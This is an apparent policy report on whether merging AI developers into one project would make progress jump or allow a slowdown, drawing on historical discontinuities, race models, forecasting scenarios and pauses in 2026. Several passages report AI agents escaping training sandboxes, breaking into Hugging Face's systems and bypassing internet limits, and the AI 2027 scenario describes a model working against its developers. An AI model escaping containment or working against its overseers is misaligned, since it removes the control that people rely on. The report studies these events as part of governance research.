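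If a foreign government's spies copied a secret model, the project's advantage over that government would shrink. Progress would be no smoother for the public, who would still see a jump when either government used the model openly.

A project's own AI systems could also expose it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an AI agent that escaped from an OpenAI training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off outside networks. Security staff elsewhere might notice such an escape before the project admitted to it.

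### Required disclosure and embedded evaluators

A legal duty to publish could replace some of the disclosure that competition now produces. OpenAI favours such a duty for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, reported that the success rate of the company's agents on two- to four-hour research tasks had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The wording of a disclosure rule would matter a lot. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both statements could be true, but only the private one would have shown readers that the company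 was about to cross a threshold it had set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A rule that required numbers would leave less room for this. If a project had to publish its best model's log-perplexity every three months, the score could fall by only about 0.04 between reports at the recent pace, which is half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The score would still miss gains from later training, and somebody would have to check it. Constantin notes that the proposal for shared limits by OpenAI's founders doesn't specify a checker or a penalty.

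Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer and can see its unreleased models and data. Anthropic has committed to having them as part of its call for a slower pace. METR's investigation was a separate, temporary arrangement, but it is the best available test of what embedded evaluators could achieve. METR saw scores for unreleased models, training records and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. Without that access, the public would not have known about Models 2, 3 and 4.

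METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most useful, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could only say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

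A worldwide monopoly would lose much of that excuse, since it would have no competitors to protect itself from. But it also wouldn't face the pressure of being compared with other developers. After OpenAI published its perplexity scores, Microsoft published one of its own, measured on the same data, and commentators asked why Anthropic had not. Earlier in the year, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one report. If one of the four had refused, the public would still have learned something from the other three, but it would learn nothing from such a report if the only project refused.

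Companies currently also disclose some information when they sell shares, whereas a government project would have no shareholders to inform. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's filing for its share sale revealed that the company had crossed its own acceleration threshold. But securities law can delay publication, which thezvi suspects is why Anthropic had not released its own perplexity figures by late November.

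### A secret national project and an open international one

A secret national project would probably classify the scores of its unreleased models. Its evaluators would need security clearance and would report to officials. The public would know roughly how many chips the project had, and perhaps that it had stopped releasing models, but could misjudge its models' abilities by a year of progress or more. Chinese and open-weight developers would still advance the public frontier, so a secret American project could hide how far ahead it was but not the general direction of the technology.

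In an international project, each member government would want proof that the others were not using the best models on their own, so its inspectors would need to see the unreleased ones. More people would then know how those models scored, which would make a lasting secret less likely. The members could still agree to keep this information from everyone else, including the public.

An open project could publish regular test scores for every model, including unreleased ones, while keeping its methods secret. OpenAI did something similar when it released its perplexity figures without explaining how it had achieved them. The project's founders would have good reason to keep its methods secret, because a published method could help someone build a forbidden rival with half a million chips. A national project could also publish its scores, but a government that merged its AI companies to stay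 ahead of China would be reluctant to tell China how far ahead it was.

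## Secret, state-run and monopoly projects in the history of technology

If putting one organization in charge tends to make progress jump, the history of technology should show some sign of it. Governments have run large projects in secret, in the open and jointly with other countries, and a private monopoly once owned one of the most productive industrial laboratories in the world. The largest collection of jumps in technological progress comes from AI Impacts, which measures each one by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals.

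### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of explosives. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. In their example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

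AI Impacts (2019) does not count it as a discontinuity if a century passes without progress and all the expected progress then arrives at once. A single AI project that kept to the old pace but published only once a year would therefore not appear as a discontinuity in data of this kind.

The sample leans heavily toward jumps. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions by asking acquaintances and people on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty. Its researchers also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They had no formal procedure for choosing cases and had not finished with about fifty of the suggestions.

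Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of at least a century. The data for many of these trends were so sparse or noisy that a surprising point meant little, so the researchers called a jump robust only if they judged it a clear departure from an established trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of a century or more in 12 of the 38 trends.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, counts 12 technologies out of 50 with big jumps. Its author guessed that a third of those would pass a stricter test as large and robust, which would be 8% of technologies, against 32% of AI Impacts' trends. AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

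### Who made the ten largest jumps

Katja Grace, one of the group's researchers, went through the ten events in a blog post, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). She did not classify them by the kind of organization behind them, but most are easy to classify this way.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Open state project |
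| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Private firm |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Private firm, with naval ships on loan |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Private firm |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Secret state project |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Private team |
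| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | Open state project |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | Secret state project |
| Soviet R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Secret state project |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | University laboratories |

Private firms and teams made four of the jumps, secret state projects three, open state projects two and universities one. Even if these ten events were a random sample, secret state projects could plausibly account for 7% to 65% of all large jumps. Grace thought better data might change one or two items on the list and would have been surprised by more than three. Three changes could remove every secret project from the list or double their number.

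The share is also hard to interpret without a count of everything people attempted. If secret state projects made up 5% of all ambitious technical efforts and produced 30% of the jumps, each was about eight times as likely to produce a jump as the other efforts. If they made up half of the efforts and produced the same 30%, each was less than half as likely. Nobody has counted the efforts, and secret projects that failed are the hardest to find.

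All three secret projects also had rivals. Germany built the Paris Gun during a war, the United States built the bomb because it feared a German one, and the Soviet Union was competing with American missile programmes. They are precedents for a national AI project that races a foreign one, but not for a worldwide monopoly, for which the closest case on the list is an Egyptian king's construction of his tomb.

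Grace's explanations of the jumps mostly have little to do with who was in charge. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. They got faster for sixteen years before they could make the crossing, so the record for crossing speed rose by all those years of gains at once. A missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first successful one was bound to beat the aeroplane by a wide margin. Someone tracking the range of rockets could have predicted that jump, just as someone tracking the ECI could have expected a sudden rise on a hard benchmark.

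One distinctive way state projects can produce a jump is by building something no customer would pay for. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record Grace knew of was around one mile. It was a poor weapon with a small payload, and the German army wanted it mainly to frighten the people of Paris. Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building.

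A private firm facing competition can make the same kind of leap by misjudging its market. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades. The size of the jump depends on the trend used for comparison. If ship sizes were already accelerating toward a vertical line, as Royal Navy data suggest, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend.

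Jumps were more common in measures that few people were trying to maximize. Sixteen of the trends track a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, that is useful but not its main purpose. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less robust ones, against 0.7 for the other 22. Grace left open whether jumps are rarer in measures that people put more effort into improving directly. If they are, the data would support Christiano's explanation of the jump in computer Go, and the worry about abilities that a single project neglects.

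Jumps also tend to accompany lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. OpenAI's first reasoning models fit this pattern, since they put the frontier above its old trend and on a steeper one.

### The Manhattan Project

People who want or fear a single AI project usually have the Manhattan Project in mind, and it produced the largest jump on the list. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, or 2,250 times as strong as the best earlier explosives. At the old rate of a fourfold improvement per millennium, that jump would have taken more than 5,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends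 in explosives* uses fuller data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years of earlier progress, or over 3,000 on less generous assumptions about the trend.

The bomb was no bargain. AI Impacts estimated what each explosive cost for the same energy, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
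| Nuclear bomb, 1946, including the cost of the project | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

The figures are rough, and those for conventional explosives count only the material, which understates their cost. They still show no sign of a jump in energy per dollar in 1945. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost of killing people. It finds that the wartime bombs roughly matched firebombing even after counting the whole project's cost, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950.

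Christiano's argument is that if investors fund every improvement that pays, progress per dollar should be smooth. Progress per kilogram could still jump, as it did with the atomic bomb, so the bomb is a weaker counterexample than it looks. However, the bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city, which changed the balance of power in a way that price per ton of explosive doesn't measure. An AI system might similarly cost no less per task than its predecessor but have an ability that no number of predecessors could match.

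#### What came from physics and what from organization

Most of the jump's size came from physics, and AI Impacts attributes it more to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy than to the chain reaction. A badly made bomb with a twentieth of the Nagasaki bomb's yield would still have been over 200 times as strong as TNT for its weight. Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful did not hold here, because almost nothing was physically possible between the best chemical explosive and a poor atomic bomb. Competing companies would therefore have had almost no intermediate products to sell.

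The Manhattan Project's organization affected when the bomb arrived more than how large a jump it was. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which Grace presumes was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. She notes that by the time people understood nuclear weapons were possible, building them on a huge scale was already worthwhile. A slower, cheaper effort would have produced the bomb later, but the jump would have been about as large.

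Secrecy made the atomic bomb a surprise to the public, but much less of one to the Soviet government. The United States hid the project almost completely from the public, which learned of the bomb when the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks after the test. The Soviet government already knew a great deal from its spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the United States kept its lead over its main rival for only four years.

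The secret part of the work was also short. The National Interest (2025) argues that the bomb resulted from decades of open science shared with allies, especially Britain, rather than from three years' work. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to keep the idea quiet, but five years later other scientists discovered fission through ordinary published research. The project's secrecy covered the engineering that followed.

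#### After the German threat

The Manhattan Project continued after its original reason had gone. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterward for this reason, but almost no one else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. An opinion piece on Common Dreams draws a parallel with AI, arguing that the fear of a German bomb justified scientists' participation even though the threat had largely subsided. The government still had a use for the weapon in the war with Japan, but many of the scientists had joined because of the German threat.

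The years after the war are a better test of a monopoly. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its largest test explosion, in 1948, was only about twice as powerful as the first. President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. In November 1952, the United States set off a device more than 400 times as powerful as its first bomb. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the strength of TNT.

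So the secret US nuclear weapons program made modest progress while it had no rival and a large advance once it had one, much as OpenAI did after GPT-4. Physics may again be part of the explanation, since Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam didn't find the design that made the hydrogen bomb practical until 1951. But this is the opposite of what we would expect if a monopoly's main danger were a large hidden jump.

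### Codes, genomes and fusion

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence world and made little use of the idea, which needed more computing power than was convenient at the time. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ publicly acknowledged in 1997 that it had made the discoveries first.

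The agency's internal lead lasted four to six years and ended because outsiders had the same idea. The lead had no effect that the public could see. The case suggests that a secret project can hold a breakthrough without using it, and that ideas requiring little equipment are hard to monopolize. The second point would apply more to AI methods than to giant training runs.

Governments began the Human Genome Project in 1990 and planned to finish it in 2005. The project was large, state-funded and open, and from 1996 its laboratories posted new DNA sequence within 24 hours. In 1998 Craig Venter founded a private company, Celera, and promised to sequence the genome in three years. The public project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and added an early draft to its plans, and the two sides announced drafts together in June 2000. Competition probably sped up the work, although sequencing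 machines were also improving and a British charity had increased its funding.

Progress on the genome was visible daily because the public project's rules required it. Celera had more reason to hold data back, since it sold access to its database. This is the opposite of what the market argument predicts, and it supports the view that a single project's founders could keep its public frontier smooth by requiring it to publish. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, recommends the genome project as a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. The genome project might be a less reassuring model for dangerous knowledge, which nobody would want to publish daily.

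ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the closest of these cases to an international AI project. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006 and expected the machine to start in 2016. In 2024 the organization postponed the start of research to 2034 and the first use of full-power fuel to 2039. The members make many of the parts and ship them to the site, which spreads the contracts among them but means that a delay by one member delays the whole project.

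ITER also shows that a slow project can plan a large step. The best earlier reactor of its type produced about two-thirds as much fusion power as the heating power put into its fuel. ITER's target is ten times the heating power, a fifteenfold improvement. But its members kept their own fusion programmes, and several private companies hope to reach that target first. If they succeed, ITER's step will be smaller. An AI monopoly that banned its rivals might still be delayed, but no competitors would be making progress in the meantime.

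### What the economic studies measure

Economists have tried to measure the effects of secrecy and monopoly on invention more systematically, using samples far larger than ten events. But they mostly count inventions, which measures the pace of progress rather than how discontinuous it is.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a wartime programme in which the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the orders together on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from early 1945 for less than one. Gross compared each invention with ordinary patents from the same year and field, and attributed the remaining difference to how long it had been kept secret.

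Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations. The gap came from citing patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which Gross interprets as a lost generation of follow-on inventions. Firms that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960.

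Gross found no such loss among the government's own research contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions. This may mean that secrecy slows outsiders more than insiders, which would help a merged AI project extend its lead. His sample excludes the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept them secret after 1945.

Part of his study comes closer to measuring a visible jump, by tracing new technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Until 1945, other patents and books used these words no more often than words from non-secret patents. That year their use rose abruptly, and it stayed higher. At least for vocabulary, ideas that had built up in secret reached the public all at once, and outsiders might see a similar jump if an AI project lifted its secrecy.

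The Bell System, a private monopoly, made over 90% of the United States' telephone equipment in 1956, and its revenue was about 1% of GDP. To settle a government antitrust suit, it agreed to license all its existing patents without royalties and to stay out of other industries. The agreement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all those in force in the country.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other companies' follow-on inventions rose by 17% over the next five years. The rise was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% for large, old companies. The 2020 journal version describes the control group as non-Bell patents that exactly matched Bell's on chosen characteristics.

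The rise occurred entirely outside telecommunications. Bell was still the main customer for telephone equipment, and its operating companies refused to connect telephones that its own subsidiary had not made. Access to Bell's knowledge did not help firms that had nobody to sell to. Similarly, making a single AI project publish its methods would do little to restore competition if the law still reserved the largest training runs for that project.

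This study also counts patents and citations, so it measures the pace of innovation. Bell Labs' history is more relevant to the size of the steps, and it doesn't fit the idea that monopolists only make small improvements. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the laser a decade later, in part because Bell could fund research with no obvious product. Watzinger and colleagues argue that the antitrust suit made the transistor spread faster. Bell's researchers also worked out cellular telephone technology in 1947, but Americans could not buy the service until 1983, though much of the delay came from the regulator's reluctance to allocate radio frequencies. A monopoly may be good at producing large inventions but slow to bring them to market, as Arrow's replacement effect would suggest.

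In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2020), Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake studied mergers among hard-disk drive makers, whose number fell from about a dozen in 1996 to three by 2016. They built a model in which firms choose each period whether to invest in research, merge, leave the industry or carry on. They estimated the model's costs from industry data, then simulated what would have happened under other rules for approving mergers.

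They found that the incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to about three and then flattens. If AI followed that pattern, merging five AI companies into three would slow progress only slightly, but merging them into one would slow it considerably. The estimate is for a mature product with falling sales, which AI is not. The model also assumes that every innovation is the same size, so it can be used to estimate how often firms innovate but not whether a monopolist would make bigger advances.

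In the model in *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown* (Olmstead-Rumsey, 2019), two firms compete in each industry, and their innovations can be small or radical. When radical innovations become less likely, leaders pull further ahead, their market share rises and growth slows. But firms cannot choose the size of their innovations, so the model shows only how that size affects market structure. A study that found large innovations alongside low concentration would therefore not prove that competition caused the large innovations.

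### What carries over to AI

This history doesn't suggest that a merger alone could produce a jump as large as the ten events. At 15 ECI points a year, even a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 150 points. By the earlier conversion, that would take about ten billion times the compute of today's leading developer, while all the working AI chips in the world together have only about 50 times that developer's compute. A jump that large would have to come from a new method or from AI improving itself, and merging projects would only affect who found it and who heard about it.

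The atomic bomb's 2,250-fold leap equaled thousands of years of progress only because explosives had been improving so slowly. Compute and better methods together now improve AI training about twelvefold a year, so a leap of the same size in AI would equal only about three years of progress. AI Impacts would not class that as even a moderate discontinuity.

A commentary in Mint criticizes the nuclear analogy, pointing out that the US government started and ran the bomb project and understood exactly what science it was using, whereas companies built today's AI. Nobody can specify a superhuman AI the way generals in 1943 could say what a successful bomb would do, so an AI project would have no obvious point at which to stop hiding its work and announce success.

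Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, thinks the comparison between AI and atomic fission soon fails, so the Manhattan Project model can't simply be applied to AI. But he also argues that institutions descended from the project could help with AI (*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, 2024), which is a more modest claim than the one behind proposals for an AI Manhattan Project.

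As Grace explains, Yudkowsky uses the analogy for the chain reaction in a single nuclear pile, not for the thousandfold gain in weapons. Either a secret state project or a private company could own such a pile, so the analogy may be right about self-improving AI without being evidence about centralization.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, is more sympathetic to the nuclear comparison. It accepts that critics often reject nuclear-inspired proposals because the technologies differ, but concludes that historical comparisons can still inform policy. It groups how this research uses nuclear history under four headings: early development, security strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules. The pace or smoothness of progress is not one of them.

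The most important difference here may be what the public already has. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful, general tool that anyone can use and improve. Before August 1945, most people had never heard of nuclear weapons. A merged AI project would take over products that people already use, and it could not repeat the surprise of 1945 without first withdrawing them.

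## Whether a single project would slow down: race models, scenarios and real pauses

Few of the historical projects had any reason to go slowly, but AI developers do, because their systems might escape their control. People who favour a single project argue that it would be freer to slow down than competing companies are. Until 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work, this argument rested on theory and invented scenarios.

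### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

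A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when:

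s = µ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if *s* is 1 or more. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking risks.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and a larger lead makes it more cautious. Its safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

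This table applies the formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

At a given level of enmity, two teams are safer than five in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But if the American labs merged, the new project would still face a Chinese one, and governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. If five teams with an enmity of 0.5 became two with an enmity of 1, the risk would fall only from 72% to 67% when teams know only their own capability. When they know everyone's, the risk would be 67% both before and after the change.

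A worldwide monopoly would have no competitors, so in this model it would take every precaution and the risk would be zero. This result depends on the model's assumptions that teams hurry only because of competition and that full precautions always work. A real project might also hurry because of impatient ministers or a budget to justify.

More teams are safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners on safety. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

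The model also complicates the case for making labs publish their progress. The risk is lowest when nobody knows anything, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the truth in 2013 because researchers did not know how hard AI would be. Today's labs know a lot about their own models, so the relevant choice is between the last two columns. Publication cuts the risk from 56% to 42% for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, but raises it from 15% to 30% with an enmity of 1 and µ = 3.

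### Spending a longer lead

Forethought applies similar reasoning to a merged Western project, whose lead over China would determine how much time it could spare. Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind, and pooling the American labs' chips would add about six and a half months of progress. If nothing else changed, the merged project would be about 13 months ahead. It could then stop for half a year and still be at least as far ahead of China as the separate companies are now.

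China's response could shrink the lead, though. It might merge its own labs, and Forethought thinks it might do so faster and more efficiently than the US. If it gained as much as the Americans had, the lead would return to its original size, with both sides closer to dangerous systems. China might also blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips, or try harder to steal the project's models, which could wipe out a 13-month lead in a day if it succeeded.

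The politics of a merger could also keep the project from using its lead to slow down. If the government had merged AI companies to beat China, an official who proposed a six-month halt would be arguing against the project's stated purpose. The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany, the rival that had prompted it, was no longer competing to build a bomb.

Merging the American companies into one project would perhaps reduce competition less than it seems, because teams inside the project might still race each other for things like chips or the right to build the next model. This would be more likely if the project kept several independent teams to preserve a variety of ideas. Its managers could stop all the teams at once, which no company can do to its rivals, but only if they did not reward the fastest team.

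Separate companies could also be more cautious than the race model implies. Regulation can limit how fast they go. They have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to look more responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose those incentives. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would probably intensify the race between the United States and China without much reducing the risk of losing control of AI. It calls its paper a rough research note and says nobody should be very confident centralizing would be good.

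### Pauses in scenarios and tabletop exercises

Some forecasters have written detailed scenarios about how a project might decide whether to slow down. These scenarios describe what the forecasters think is plausible. They are useful for checking whether the steps fit together, but they are not evidence that the steps would happen.

The best known scenario is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues at the non-profit AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's AI compute. A Chinese project called DeepCent has 10% and is two months behind. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them, and the story splits into two endings.

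In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going, the US government deploys its AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone. The scenario's summary mentions pooled compute only in the other ending, where a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which made AI research 70 times faster, and replaces it with a more transparent model that makes research only 20 times faster.

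This erases OpenBrain's lead. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute to 50%. By December the two countries are level, and by February 2028 the extra chips have put OpenBrain ahead again.

So in AI 2027, one of several competing companies slows down, under pressure from the government and the public, and the merger makes up for the lost time. The merged project does not slow down again. In April 2028, some researchers beg for more time to check whether their new superhuman model is safe, but the project continues because DeepCent is close behind. Superintelligence arrives only four months later than in the race ending. AI 2027 favors the decision to slow down but states that this ending is not a recommendation.

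AI Futures Project has since moved away from the assumption of one dominant company. By early 2026 several firms were competing for the lead, so its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Under the race model, that would leave OpenBrain even less time for caution.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's plan for a much longer slowdown would delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries rather than using a single project. In the accompanying story, "Plan A", American officials are alarmed, but analysts warn them that if the US slowed down alone, China would overtake it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the president responds by proposing joint rules, which China accepts. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios likewise use separate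 variables for whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralized or decentralized.

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, labs and AIs. One player has compared two of them. In the first, the United States had a competent government that feared AI and led an international agreement to pause. Even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the Americans to back China's counterproposal, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent government that feared AI, and the other actors behaved as the players expected them to in reality. China had nothing to offer the Americans, who were ahead and unwilling to stop, and the AIs won easily.

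The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to act. In one phase, the leading lab did not release its best model, and a single AI with nearly half the world's compute was far ahead of the rest. Two games are very little evidence, but they illustrate that a pause depends mainly on whether the leader wants one. A merger would leave that decision to fewer people, which helps only if they want to slow down.

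### The pauses of 2026

By July 2026, leading AI developers were saying that progress might soon have to slow but that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work that year.

| Period | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
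| February to June | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | About 4 months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | 2 weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | At most about 8 weeks for the model it released in November |
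| From November | Anthropic | The start of its next training run | At least 6 weeks |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's August pause followed an accident in which two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the September pause lasted at most about eight weeks.

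#### Whether rivals prevented pauses

These five pauses happened even though competitors were close behind when each began. But a pause that a company considers and rejects leaves no public record, so we can't tell from this list how many there would have been without rivals.

The clearest sign that rivalry prevents some pauses is a change in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the leader's rule in the race model, where a team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

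If a merged project followed the same policy, a 13-month lead would presumably count as significant, and a worldwide monopoly would always have to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Today's leading American companies are often only weeks or months apart, so such a policy might rarely require them to pause. Anthropic did pause some of its training in August without a large lead, so it has sometimes been more cautious than its policy required, but it gave up much less than it would have by stopping development.

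A few months after Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, it argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI work, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that summer also wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate pause.

#### Whether rivals shortened or taxed them

The pauses in training lasted weeks, which is consistent with pressure from rivals cutting them short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later. Its public statements don't show whether it had finished its safety work or felt it could not wait longer. Nobody knows how long it would have paused without competitors.

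The progress lost to a pause is easier to estimate. At 15 ECI points a year, a two-week halt to all progress would set a company back about 0.6 points, and an eight-week halt about 2.3. The typical lead at the public frontier lasts about seven weeks, so an eight-week halt would be enough to lose it, and Anthropic did take the record after OpenAI's September pause. These estimates are upper limits because a company that stops its main training runs can still do other research.

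Both companies say their restraint sets them back, and both want rules that would impose the same restraint on their rivals, so they have a reason to emphasize the setback. OpenAI complains more specifically that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. This uncertainty can make a pause look more damaging than it is, since a company may fear losing ground to a rival that has also stopped. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training.

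The five cases suggest that rivalry makes short pauses harder and probably rules out long ones. A single project would avoid most of that difficulty. But some of the pressure to pause came from outside the company that paused. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Forethought points out that a merger would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose a project's mistakes, and a secret project could more easily hide an accident.

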